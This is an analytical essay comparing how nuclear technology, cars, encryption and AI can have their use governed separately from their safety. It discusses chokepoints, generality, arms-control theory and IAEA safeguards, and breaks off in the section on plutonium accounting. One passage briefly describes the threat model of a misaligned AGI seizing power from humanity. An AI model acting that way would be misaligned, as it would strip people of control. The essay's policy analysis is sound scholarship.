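# Governing a technology's use separately from its safety: chokepoints and generality in nuclear technology, cars, encryption and AI

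## What it means to govern safety and use separately

Governing a technology involves keeping it from going wrong and deciding who may use it and for what. Sometimes the same people do both jobs, but in nuclear power they mostly don't. A reactor engineer works to prevent a meltdown, while inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit the same plant to check that nobody has diverted its plutonium to a bomb. Success at one job is little evidence of success at the other, since a reactor could supply a weapons programme for forty years without an accident.

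A good deal of technical research on AI safety relies on this division of work. Many researchers try to get an AI system to do what its operator intends, and leave it to law and politics to settle who the operator is and what the operator may do with the system. That plan is sensible if law and politics can do their part, and older technologies offer some evidence on when they can.

### Five terms

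*Safety* means that a technology does what its makers and legitimate operators intend, without accidents. A gas cooker is safe if it doesn't leak and lights when someone turns the knob. This definition is narrower than the everyday one, since a cooker still counts as safe when someone uses it to make illegal drugs.

*Use governance* means setting and enforcing rules on who may use a technology and for what purposes. A pharmacist who asks for a prescription before handing over morphine is enforcing such a rule.

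*Separation* means that different bodies govern safety and use, with different tools, and that neither has to redo the other's work. For example, a morphine manufacturer makes sure that each tablet contains the right dose and nothing harmful, while doctors and pharmacists decide who gets the tablets. This doesn't require the manufacturer to invent a tablet that works only on people in real pain, or the pharmacist to run a chemistry laboratory.

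A *chokepoint* is a scarce input or step that a dangerous use requires and that few parties control. For example, a forger needs the right paper to make convincing banknotes. Few mills make it, so the police can watch the mills instead of every printer.

*Generality* is the range of purposes a technology can serve without being redesigned. A dialysis machine has low generality because it only cleans blood. The same kitchen knife can slice bread, open parcels or kill someone, so it is more general. A chokepoint and low generality are the two features that might make it possible to govern a technology's use separately from its safety.

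### Training, compute and weights

A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks, from summarising text to writing computer code, and companies build the same model into many products. The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a *weight*. During *training*, developers run the model through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Training and running a model both require *compute*, which means computing power and also the specialised chips that supply it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the most demanding stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions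 of dollars. A later stage, post-training, refines the model's behaviour, for instance by rewarding the answers that people prefer.

A trained model's weights are a file that people can copy. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the 2.8 trillion weights of its model Kimi K3. According to the software developer Simon Willison (2026), the download is 1.56 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. Anyone with the file and enough compute can run the model without asking its maker.

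### The division of labour in AI alignment

Researchers use the word *alignment* for the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the right aims, and they disagree about what that includes. Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) gives an influential narrow definition, in which an AI is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do.

Christiano compares the AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what H wants. Suppose the assistant buys apples, believing that H likes them, when H prefers oranges. The assistant has made a mistake but is still aligned, because the definition concerns motives, not knowledge or ability. Learning more about H's tastes would make the assistant better but not more aligned. Christiano also separates alignment, the problem of getting an AI to try to do the right thing, from the problem of working out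 which thing is right.

Christiano draws the line there for a practical reason. He accepts that a broader definition would be defensible, but thinks it would bring in many problems that are much less urgent and probably need totally different techniques. He still includes these other problems in *AI alignment landscape*, the slides from a 2019 talk, which divide the task of "making AI go well" into alignment, competence and coping with the impacts of AI. In the slides, policy work can help developers bear the extra cost of building aligned systems, and it can also help society cope with AI's impacts.

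Others have put the division more bluntly. *The technical alignment problem*, a chapter of an online series on AI safety, defines the problem as building an AI that has the motivations its designers want it to have, and the definition is "deliberately agnostic" about what those are. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from very capable AI, says that technical solutions are only half of the picture and that effective governance should complement them.

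There are good reasons to govern safety and use separately. People who are good at training neural networks have no special skill at deciding what a police force should be allowed to do. Laws on use also depend to some extent on alignment, because punishing an operator for what an AI system does will deter very little if the operator can't control the system. An alignment method that works for any aim can serve a regulator as well as a company. Shah and colleagues point out that if developers can train models towards arbitrary targets, governments can hold models to standards too fuzzy to write down exactly.

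But the definition applies to any H. An AI that tries its best for H is aligned whether H is a hospital or a secret police force. Good results therefore depend on someone else deciding who gets to be H and being able to stop H from using the system for certain things. Christiano is defining a research problem and doesn't claim that anyone can do this. Companies and researchers assume that someone can when they treat alignment as the main route to safe and beneficial AI, because an aligned system is beneficial only if its use is under some control.

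Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, apply this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI superior to humans at virtually every kind of intellectual work. A misaligned AGI might take power from humanity, while a fully aligned one would pursue the goals of the people who control it, including malicious goals, and could give them more power than any existing technology does. Misuse on that scale seems to require alignment, since a would-be dictator can't carry out a plan with a system that won't follow it. Progress on alignment would therefore make governing use more important. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that some approaches to alignment could in principle leave the risk of misuse unchanged, but that many current techniques plausibly raise it, and they consider good governance one of the essential remedies. Their argument depends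 on an AI far more powerful than anything around it. For present systems, they say only that the same tradeoff might exist in a milder form.

*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) describes a more immediate version. Developers use alignment methods to stop models from spreading hate speech or dangerous instructions. The methods aren't limited to those purposes, and a government could use them to make models suppress whatever it dislikes. This requires only that someone with different values be in charge of the training, so it could happen without superhuman AI.

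Not everyone accepts the narrow definition. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) find three rival ideals of alignment. Some researchers call an AI aligned if it reliably performs the tasks people give it. Others want to keep future AI systems from pursuing undesirable aims of their own and escaping human control. A third group calls a system misaligned if it creates or worsens harmful trends in society, including when powerful or malicious people use AI that works exactly as they intend. Researchers who hold this third view can't leave misuse to another profession, because it is part of the problem they set out to solve. Jha and colleagues also warn against confusing the boundaries of a scientific field with policy distinctions. A field may have excellent reasons for not studying misuse, but that doesn't mean an agency exists that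 can prevent it.

Some critics think the split itself is a mistake. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that dividing alignment into a technical question (how to encode values) and a normative one (which values to encode) hides failures that come from poor information or from whom the system serves. It treats governance as the main means of alignment rather than an outside constraint on it. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (2026) makes the simpler objection that a system can carry out its operator's intentions faithfully and still work against the public. Both papers may be right about what "alignment" ought to mean, but that doesn't settle the practical question of whether a separate body could police the use of AI well. A wider definition wouldn't create such a body, and the narrow one would do little damage if such a body existed.

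AI companies don't fully separate governing safety from governing use. Shah and colleagues plan for a developer's safety staff to govern use by training models to refuse harmful requests, monitoring for users who seek dangerous capabilities, and restricting some models to vetted groups. They define misuse as a user causing harm against the developer's intent, and misalignment as the AI system knowingly doing so, so neither term covers a developer who intends harm. Not everyone agrees that developers should have the last word on use. The US Department of War took offence when the AI company Anthropic refused to cross its own red line on bulk domestic surveillance, an episode that prompted the essay *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy*.

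### When separation counts as working

Many technologies have a rule book for users and an office to administer it, which by itself proves little. Separation works for a technology when four things are true:

- (a) A body other than the safety engineers sets the rules on use.
- (b) The rules can take effect without anyone redesigning the technology.
- (c) Misuse measurably falls or stays low.
- (d) Legitimate use survives.

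Condition (a) depends on who makes the rules. If a parliament lists the requests an AI model must refuse, the condition is met, even when the AI company has to apply the list. It isn't met if the company writes the list itself, however sensible the list is.

The problem is then with (b). If people crush morphine tablets to inject them, and the government orders a tablet that won't crush, the tablet's designers have to carry out a rule about use. With AI, a developer can close a customer's account without changing the model, but training the model to refuse a request changes its weights, and so changes the model for every user. A filter that blocks harmful inputs and outputs is somewhere in between, because the developer has to build it into the product but can adjust it without retraining the model.

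Even nuclear power meets (b) only in part. Designers long left safeguards, the IAEA's measures for detecting diversion, until late in the design of a plant. *Safety, Security and Safeguards from a Regulatory Perspective* (2023), by a working group of the SMR Regulators' Forum, attributes this partly to the fact that an outside international party was responsible for safeguards. The forum brings together nuclear regulators to discuss small modular reactors (SMRs), which are factory-built plants of up to about 300 megawatts. Its working group wants the designers of these reactors to plan for inspection from the start. In a compact plant, safety concerns may keep inspectors out of some areas while the reactor runs, so designers have to provide another way to carry out the checks. Designers still have no say over what a country may do with its plutonium, but they have to allow for inspections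 when they lay out the plant.

Checking whether condition (c) is met requires a count of misuse and some idea of what would have happened without the rules. A fall in misuse after a rule takes effect is better evidence than a consistently low level, which may only mean that few people wanted to misuse the technology or knew how. Even a fall can have another cause, such as a cheaper substitute.

Condition (d) is included because a blunt restriction can easily meet (c). A government could all but end the abuse of prescription morphine by banning morphine, but patients would then have to go without it after surgery. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) calls the general problem the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, meaning that measures against misuse also prevent some legitimate use. It left for future research the question of how much legitimate use the filters on language models and image generators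 prevent. It also argues that restrictions on AI capabilities will become easier to justify as the potential harm from misuse grows and other defences fall short. If the only way to impose such a restriction is to retrain the model, it may well reduce misuse, but it fails (b), and the people who build the system again have to govern its use.

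## Why a chokepoint or a narrow range of uses might make separation possible

To stop people misusing a technology, a government has to find them and write a rule that stops them without spoiling the technology for everyone else. A chokepoint makes misusers easier to find, and a narrow range of uses makes misuse easier to recognise and the rule easier to write.

### How each condition would work

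In the banknote example, police who watch the paper mills might have to visit three firms instead of a million printer owners, nearly all of them innocent. They can ask each mill who bought paper and why, and step in before anyone has forged a note, without requiring any change to the design of printers.

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* defines the Misuse Chain as the steps someone has to complete before a misuse causes harm. A chokepoint is a step that requires something only a few parties can supply. For example, forging banknotes has a chokepoint if it requires paper that only a few mills make. The chokepoint stops working if forgers learn to make the paper themselves, find a substitute or steal several years' supply. It also works badly if the paper has many honest uses. If many people also used it for wedding invitations, the mills would have thousands of customers and no easy way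 to tell which were forgers.

A narrow range of uses also helps because misuse is easier to recognize and to ban without hindering legitimate use. A taxi meter only works out fares, so an inspector who finds one running fast knows the driver is overcharging. A law against tampering with meters barely affects honest drivers, because no honest job requires a fast meter. Kitchen knives are much harder to regulate. Nobody can tell from a knife in a shopping bag what its owner plans to do, and a ban on sharp knives would make ordinary cooking difficult.

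### Wheels, cars and computers

Doctorow (2011), in *The Coming War on General Computation*, a talk at a hackers' conference, tried to explain why laws that work for cars go wrong for computers. He said politicians who know little about engineering can still pass good laws because they use rules of thumb, asking whether a law will work and how much else it will disturb. No parliament would regulate wheels to stop bank robbers from driving away, since nobody knows how to make a wheel that works for honest drivers and fails for robbers. But a parliament could ban hands-free phones in cars. People might dispute the evidence that the phones are dangerous, but few would say that a car without one is no longer a car.

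Doctorow describes a car as a specialised machine with many features, and a law can remove one feature without ruining the rest. A general-purpose computer can run any program that someone writes for it, so it has no spreadsheet or game part to take out. Because such programs look like features, a politician might reasonably ask for a computer that runs everything except one kind of program. To meet that request, the maker has to produce what Doctorow calls "a computer with spyware", with added software that watches what the owner does and overrides her commands.

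His evidence came from the long effort to stop people copying software, music and films. Software companies sold floppy disks with deliberate defects, or required customers to plug in a special device to run a program. Paying customers hated this, while skilled programmers removed the protection and shared the unprotected copies. A 1996 copyright treaty led to laws against breaking digital locks, but copying still got easier. Sony even put hidden software on 6 million music CDs to monitor customers' computers for attempts to read the sound files.

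Doctorow expected other industries to make the same demands, because computers were replacing the fixed parts of their machines. Radio regulators had always assumed that a radio's properties were set at the factory. But the owner of a baby monitor built on a software-defined radio can turn it into a transmitter on air traffic control frequencies by loading a different program. A technology with a narrow range of uses can therefore become general.

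Doctorow is right about wheels, but his argument is about control through design, which would fail condition (b) anyway because engineers would have to carry out the rule on use. It doesn't rule out laws against what people do with a technology. Bank robbery is still illegal, for example, and the police still catch robbers. Such laws depend on someone noticing the offence and finding the offender, which may be harder with a computer than with a car, since a passer-by can see a car being driven badly.

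The phone example also proves less than it seems to. A hands-free phone is dangerous because it distracts the driver, so the ban prevents accidents but doesn't stop anyone from using a car to flee a robbery. For that purpose, a car is as general as its wheels, because nobody can build one that works for everyone except robbers. Cars are narrow with respect to dangerous driving but general with respect to crime, so how narrow a technology is depends partly on which misuse the law is trying to stop.

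Doctorow also predicted that bans on particular programs or messages would be "wholly ineffective". Condition (c) requires only that misuse fall, and he doesn't estimate how much copying would have occurred without copy protection. A digital lock that stops most customers from copying may reduce copying overall, even if experts can break it. His complaint that the locks punish paying customers, which concerns condition (d), doesn't depend on such an estimate.

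The argument applies less well to AI models than to wheels, because developers can train a model to refuse some requests and still help with the rest. But that raises the problem with condition (b) again.

### When states can check each other

The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) asked in *Dual Use Deception* when rival states can agree to limit a weapon whose technology also has civilian uses. Civilian use alone can't prevent agreement, because almost all weapons technology has some civilian use and states have still signed treaties on much of it. Vaynman and Volpe think agreement depends on two properties of the technology.

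*Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by whether the military and civilian versions look alike, whether developers make them the same way, whether owners deploy them in similar patterns, and how fast someone can convert one into the other. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship by its heavy guns and armour, but many military drones look just like civilian ones.

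*Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It is close to generality, but it also depends on cost, because cheaper technologies spread further. Satellites had low integration in the 1950s, when they were used for a little surveillance and science. Aircraft have had high integration for about a century.

These properties matter because states need information to check that a rival is keeping to a treaty, and an inspector who gathers it may learn other secrets as well. If military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, states need closer inspection. If the technology is everywhere, closer inspection gives more away. For example, an inspector who visits a civilian drone factory to make sure that it isn't building armed drones could also learn how the country makes its other drones. The two properties can combine in four ways:

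| | Military use easy to tell from civilian | Military use hard to tell from civilian |
|---|---|---|
| **Low integration** | "Permissive zone": few obstacles to a treaty (long-range rockets since 1970) | States need intrusive inspection and can bear it (nuclear technology) |
| **High integration** | States watch from a distance or restrict inspections (warships, aircraft) | "Dead zone": states need intrusive inspection and can't bear it (cyber weapons, drones since 2006) |

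To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe listed the 24 technologies that states have used as weapons, or to carry them, in the modern era. Five changed enough over time to count twice, which makes 29 episodes. Two episodes fall in the permissive zone and five in the dead zone. In another six, the uses are hard to tell apart but the technology is niche, and in the remaining 16, the uses are easy to tell apart but the technology is widespread. Vaynman and Volpe themselves judge that 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral.

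Nuclear technology is the main example of a niche technology whose uses are hard to tell apart. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for a bomb. A US official wrote in 1967 that intelligence could often find a nuclear plant but usually couldn't establish what went on inside, so verification needed inspectors on site. States could accept inspectors because nuclear technology has few uses and is separate from most other military and industrial activity, so inspecting a reactor reveals little about, for example, a country's tanks. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal nuclear trade secrets, but they raised no wider military fear. They also saw inspections as a way to show Moscow that West Germany wasn't secretly building a bomb.

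Space technology moved from the permissive zone to the dead zone. In the 1960s satellites had few uses, and US intelligence agencies were confident they could tell a scientific satellite from an armed one. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and armed forces and businesses had begun to rely on satellites for many purposes. Three rounds of US-Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might reveal too much about other American systems.

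Drones and cyber weapons are in the dead zone for similar reasons. After US regulators issued the first commercial drone licence in 2006, civilian drones multiplied and came to resemble many military ones. With a few changes, the same drone could help in a disaster or drop a bomb. Cyber weapons are even harder to distinguish from civilian tools, as Vaynman and Volpe explain in their appendix, because security firms test their clients' defences with the tools that attackers use. Banks and armies may both have good reasons to own the same software, and neither wants a rival to inspect its network.

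Long-range missiles and space rockets, by contrast, became easier to tell apart. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in the 1960s, when the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. By the early 1970s it was putting missiles in underground silos and launching spacecraft from well-known sites with larger rockets. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Rockets and satellites are probably the best evidence for the theory, because the technology changed while the main rivals stayed the same. But relations between the rivals also changed, so even these cases don't isolate the effect of the technology.

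The evidence from motor vehicles is weaker. Vaynman and Volpe put them in the dead zone because a pickup truck with a machine gun mounted on the back becomes an ordinary truck once the gun is removed. They count the absence of a treaty on pickup trucks as strong support for the theory, but they report no attempt to negotiate one. Elsewhere they warn that including semiconductors and other technologies that states had little reason to limit would exaggerate the effect of technology. That warning seems to apply to pickup trucks too.

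The ratings are also a matter of judgement. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares AI with earlier targets of arms control, rates civilian and military nuclear technology as separable, because inspectors can monitor how far a plant enriches its uranium. Vaynman and Volpe rate the two as hard to tell apart, because the same plant can serve either purpose. Both descriptions are correct, so the ratings differ only in the weight given to each fact.

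Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell what a technology is for by looking at it, while a chokepoint limits how many places the observer has to look. A technology can have one without the other. Nuclear technology has a chokepoint because few plants can make fissile material, but its distinguishability is low because any of those plants might be making it for a bomb. Machine guns are highly distinguishable, since anyone can see what they are for, but many factories can make them, so they have no comparable chokepoint.

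Vaynman and Volpe's theory is also about treaties between rival states, not laws within one state. A police officer who stops a speeding driver doesn't expose military secrets, so traffic laws can be effective even if cars are in the dead zone for arms control. The existence of a treaty also doesn't prove that misuse fell. The Biological Weapons Convention, the one agreement in the dead zone, has no system of verification.

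Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control military AI by treaty to face "insurmountable challenges", because an AI system's purpose may be hidden in its code and many other systems will use the same methods. They suggest that states focus on how others use such technologies instead of on what they possess. Like punishing robbers instead of regulating wheels, this approach lets governments respond only after the damage is done. The 24 technologies don't include encryption or computer chips, which aren't weapons in themselves, so the data don't directly test either case.

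### Nuclear technology, biology and computing

Scarcity is more prominent in *Concluding Observations* (Harris, 2016), the last chapter of a book from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Harris ranks nuclear technology as the easiest of three technologies to govern, followed by biological technology and then information technology.

At the time, 15 countries had plants for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, and fewer than ten supplied the equipment and reactors. Biological weapons have many more possible ingredients than nuclear weapons. The Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate their export controls, listed more than 125 pathogens and toxins and nine categories of equipment. Most cyber weapons need no special material, and the internet already linked about 15 billion devices. Harris concludes that the development of cyber weapons is nearly impossible to govern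 because it has no chokepoints.

Harris also lists 27 kinds of governance measure, from treaties to codes of ethics. The list shows 22 for nuclear technology, 25 for biological technology and five for information technology. Biology has more kinds of measure than nuclear technology even though it is harder to govern, so the number is a poor guide to how well they work. One of the two measures that biology lacks is international inspection, which nuclear technology has. Harris adds that the rules on nuclear safety are "entirely distinct" from those against the spread and theft of weapons material, which isn't true in biology. The World Health Organization's laboratory guidance, for instance, covers both accidents and security.

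Harris also gives explanations other than scarcity. Nuclear technology began in government weapons programmes, and governments have remained central to it, whereas private organisations have the largest stake in biology and computing. After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, everyone also knew what a nuclear weapon could do. Cyberattacks had caused plenty of economic damage by 2016 but had not led to concerted controls. Harris suggests this may be partly because nobody had died.

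Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, adds encryption, the internet and genetic engineering to the comparison. Vermeer considers whether each technology is dangerous, whether it has both military and civilian uses, whether competing to develop it takes large resources, and whether it involves physical things that someone can control. Nuclear technology meets all four criteria. Of the four technologies, only encryption involves no physical things that someone can control, and Vermeer treats the US attempt to restrict its export as a cautionary tale.

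Vermeer points out that even with nuclear weapons, governments have concentrated on material, tests and missiles because they can't make anyone forget a leaked secret. Knowledge and software are much harder to control than objects. This supports the idea of a chokepoint, but only if the scarce thing is hard to copy.

Vermeer doesn't think that any of these histories fits AI as a whole, and gives a conditional verdict:

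- If AI threatens broad harm, takes large resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor, parts of the nuclear system may suit it.
- If AI poses little risk, governments could leave most decisions to private bodies, as they did with the internet.
- If AI is dangerous and easy to develop, shared norms among researchers, as in genetic engineering, might help. Vermeer warns governments against repeating the fight over encryption, and adds that they may have no effective physical control if people can build dangerous models on ordinary computers.

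More than one of these conditions can hold at once. A rule that works on the few companies able to develop leading models may not affect people who download the weights of older models.

### The empty cell

Nuclear material, cars and encryption differ in whether they have a chokepoint and in how general they are:

| | Low generality | High generality |
|---|---|---|
| **Chokepoint** | Nuclear material | *Empty* |
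| **No chokepoint** | Cars | Encryption |

Fissile material is the least controversial case, because it has few uses and few plants can produce it. Encryption performs one operation, scrambling data so that only someone with the key can read it, but banks, hospitals, online shops and criminals all use it. Anyone can copy the software, so there is no scarce supply to monitor.

Cars are harder to classify. Large firms make most of them, but a dangerous driver can borrow, steal or buy one second-hand, so controlling factories does little to control drivers. Whether cars count as having few uses depends on which misuse the law is meant to prevent, as Doctorow's example showed. They belong in the low-generality column for dangerous driving, the subject of most traffic law, but would belong with encryption if the problem were robbers' getaways.

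If governing use separately from safety has worked for nuclear material and cars but failed for encryption, a narrow range of uses alone could explain the result, because nuclear material and cars both have one and encryption doesn't. Another explanation is that either a narrow range of uses or a chokepoint is enough, since only encryption has neither. For a technology with many uses and a chokepoint, separation should fail under the first explanation and succeed under the second. These three cases can't decide between the explanations because none of them is such a technology.

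This may be the most important cell of the table for AI. A general-purpose model has an enormous range of uses, so a chokepoint would have to make separation possible on its own. Advanced chips are the obvious candidate, although according to an article in War on the Rocks, the same cluster of chips may serve both permitted research and military programmes. Among older technologies, chemicals and synthetic DNA come closest to combining a chokepoint with general use. They have a huge range of legitimate uses, but some dangerous projects require particular materials that a supplier can refuse to sell. They fit the cell only partly, because many of those materials have more than one source.

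### Other explanations for the same pattern

Even a full table would have only a few cases, and they differ in many ways besides the two conditions. One nuclear weapon can destroy a city, while a car crash rarely kills more than a few people and encryption does harm only by helping someone else do it. To prevent the destruction of a city, a government may accept intrusive inspections that it would never accept to catch fraudsters. If so, the severity of the harm could explain the success of nuclear controls better than the scarcity of plutonium does.

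Ownership also differs. States created the nuclear industry and could attach conditions to it from the start, but they have had to impose rules on carmakers and software companies that already had customers. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of studies comparing AI with nuclear technology, finds that researchers often cite private industry's dominance of AI as a difference. The review also lists the fact that AI is based on intangible software, which relates more closely to the absence of a chokepoint.

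Shared norms can sometimes restrain people even without a chokepoint or a narrow range of uses. In the 1970s, biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and leading researchers proposed pausing certain experiments until they understood the risks. As Vermeer recounts, laboratories around the world kept to the pause, and participants at a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California agreed on how to resume. The researchers were a small group who shared a view of the danger. Norms were less effective in 2018, when a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first babies with edited genomes. Other researchers had known of the work and hadn't stopped it.

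Demand also varies. Millions of people want cars and private messages, but few governments want nuclear weapons badly enough to bear the cost. Vermeer counts ten states that have acquired them out of dozens that could have. The rest may have held back partly for their own reasons, which would make nuclear controls look more effective than they are.

With one case in each cell, any of these differences could produce the same pattern as chokepoints and generality. Adding one more technology would help only a little, because it would also differ in its level of harm, owners, norms and demand. Changes within a single technology are more informative, as they were with rockets and satellites. If suppliers of a dangerous chemical start checking their customers, and misuse falls while demand stays the same, the checks are a plausible cause. But if misuse falls because people have switched to another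 chemical, the supplier was not much of a chokepoint.

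## Nuclear material and the separation of reactor safety from safeguards

The rules for nuclear power separate safety from use more sharply than those for almost any other technology. Nuclear power also has a chokepoint that has weakened since the 1960s, so it can show how misuse changes when a dangerous material becomes easier to make.

### Who makes the rules

Reactor safety is mainly a national matter. A company that wants to run a reactor needs a licence from its own country's regulator, which in the United States is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the licence conditions have the force of law. The IAEA publishes international safety standards, but countries can mostly choose whether to adopt them. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety binds its members, but they check compliance by reviewing one another's reports and have no international inspectors.

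The rules on use come from a treaty that does provide for inspectors, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968. Under it, five countries that already had nuclear weapons kept them, and every other member promised not to acquire any and to accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear activities. In return, members agreed to share civilian technology and to work in good faith towards disarmament. If a country breaks its safeguards agreement, the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors can formally find it in noncompliance. Harris therefore had good reason to call nuclear safety rules "entirely distinct" from nonproliferation measures.

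The IAEA even separates some of its own tasks. In *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, Acton describes a "firewall" between the agency's safeguards work and its nuclear security work, which aims to protect material from thieves and terrorists. An inspector who notices a flimsy lock on a plutonium store during a safeguards visit is not allowed to report it officially.

A division this strict can leave some work undone. In 2009 GE Hitachi asked the NRC for a licence to build a new kind of plant that would enrich uranium with lasers. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, above the 0.7 per cent found in nature. Most power stations need slightly enriched uranium and bombs need highly enriched uranium, so a smaller, cheaper method might also help a country make bomb material in secret. The NRC held that its only role in preventing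 this was to check how the company handled classified information, and that the rest was up to the executive branch. As Acton recounts, the executive branch ignored the question, and the NRC granted the licence in 2012. Of the organisations with detailed knowledge of the process, only GE Hitachi itself tried to assess the danger. Its assessment was reportedly seven pages long, including three pages of authors' biographies.

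Safety and safeguards work sometimes help each other. In 2005 a pipe at Thorp, a British plant that recovered plutonium from spent reactor fuel, leaked for months, spilling liquid that contained about 190 kilograms of plutonium. Several safety instruments were faulty. According to *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005), the first warning came from the plant's safeguards department, whose accounts didn't balance.

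Reactor safety and safeguards also overlap at the design stage, as with small modular reactors. For its 2026 symposium, the IAEA scheduled a training day on applying safeguards to new reactor designs, according to Madden (2026) in *Viewpoint*.

### Why the material was the hard part

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Plutonium forms inside reactors and must be separated from the intensely radioactive spent fuel, a process called reprocessing. Uranium is mined and must then be enriched. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, call the production of this material the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon.

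The first large enrichment plant, at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was so big that few countries could have afforded one like it and none could easily have hidden one. At its wartime peak, it employed some 12,000 people under a 44-acre roof. By 1945 it used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit, according to a passage quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025).

Knowledge was much less scarce, as the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California found in a secret project called the Nth Country Experiment. In 1960 France had become the fourth country to test a nuclear bomb, and American analysts had begun to worry about an unknown "Nth" country that would be next. Livermore wanted to know whether such a country could design a weapon without access to secrets. National Security Archive (2025) published newly declassified records of the project and describes how it worked.

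In the spring of 1964, the laboratory gave the task to two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They had to design a weapon that would noticeably affect a small country's foreign relations even if the country built only a few. They could use the laboratory's computers, but the literature they read and the technical help they got had to be unclassified. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, because they might have learned from a weapons expert's raised eyebrow that an idea was wrong.

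The experimenters finished a draft report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, and presented their plutonium weapon design for a hypothetical test in April 1967. The laboratory waited until after their last briefing to tell them that it would have worked, with an explosion of the same order as the one at Hiroshima. The weapon would have been too large for a missile but would have fitted in an aeroplane or a truck.

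The experiment left out plutonium production, which the report listed as the major expense of a weapons programme. The three physicists could assume that their imaginary country had plutonium, laboratories and factories. A real country would need a reactor and processing plants, which the report estimated would cost about $60 million, plus $10 million a year for fuel and the salaries of several hundred people.

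Nobody built the weapon either, so the experiment didn't test whether a new team could manufacture one. Much of that skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and can't fully write down. The participants were also unusually able. Asked at a briefing whether any three physicists could have done it, James Frank, who edited the report, suggested not, because these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. The result therefore shows that secrecy alone couldn't keep a capable country from a workable design, but not that making a bomb was easy. That left the nuclear material as the best thing to control.

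### How safeguards work

Safeguards are a way of watching the material without banning its civilian use. They proceed in four main steps.

1. **Declaration.** The government tells the IAEA what nuclear material it has and where. The standard agreement doesn't limit what a country may do with the material, as long as the country declares all of it and lets inspectors check. A country can therefore enrich uranium close to weapons grade without breaking the agreement.
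2. **Material accounting.** Inspectors compare what entered a plant with what left it and what remains. This works because, outside a reactor, the quantity of each isotope stays essentially the same. If 100 kilograms of uranium-235 go into an enrichment plant, 100 kilograms should be in the product, the waste and the equipment.
3. **Seals and cameras.** An inspector closes a container with a seal that shows whether anyone has opened it, and cameras record what happens between visits. If the seal is intact, the inspector doesn't have to measure everything inside again.
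4. **Inspection.** Inspectors visit, count items, check seals and take samples. They can't measure everything, so they check a selection and draw statistical conclusions about the rest.

In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). These safeguards cannot physically stop a government from taking its own plutonium. Acton notes that people often compare them to a burglar alarm rather than a door lock, because they deter by making discovery likely, and they deter well only if other countries respond to the alarm.

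Inspectors need to know how much missing material should worry them. The IAEA uses a *significant quantity*, which it defines as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". It also has goals for how quickly it should detect the loss of that amount:

| Material | Significant quantity | Goal for detecting the loss |
|---|---|---|
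| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | The same amounts | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

A bomb can be made with less than a significant quantity of material. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and its budget is already short. The threshold therefore reflects both physics and what member countries will pay for.

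### When a small error is larger than a bomb

Accounting is precise enough when inspectors can count the material in pieces, such as fuel rods. It is much harder at a reprocessing plant, where plutonium flows through pipes and tanks as a liquid or a powder. Lyman illustrates the problem with a 1990 calculation by Marvin Miller of MIT for the Rokkasho plant in Japan, which was designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year.

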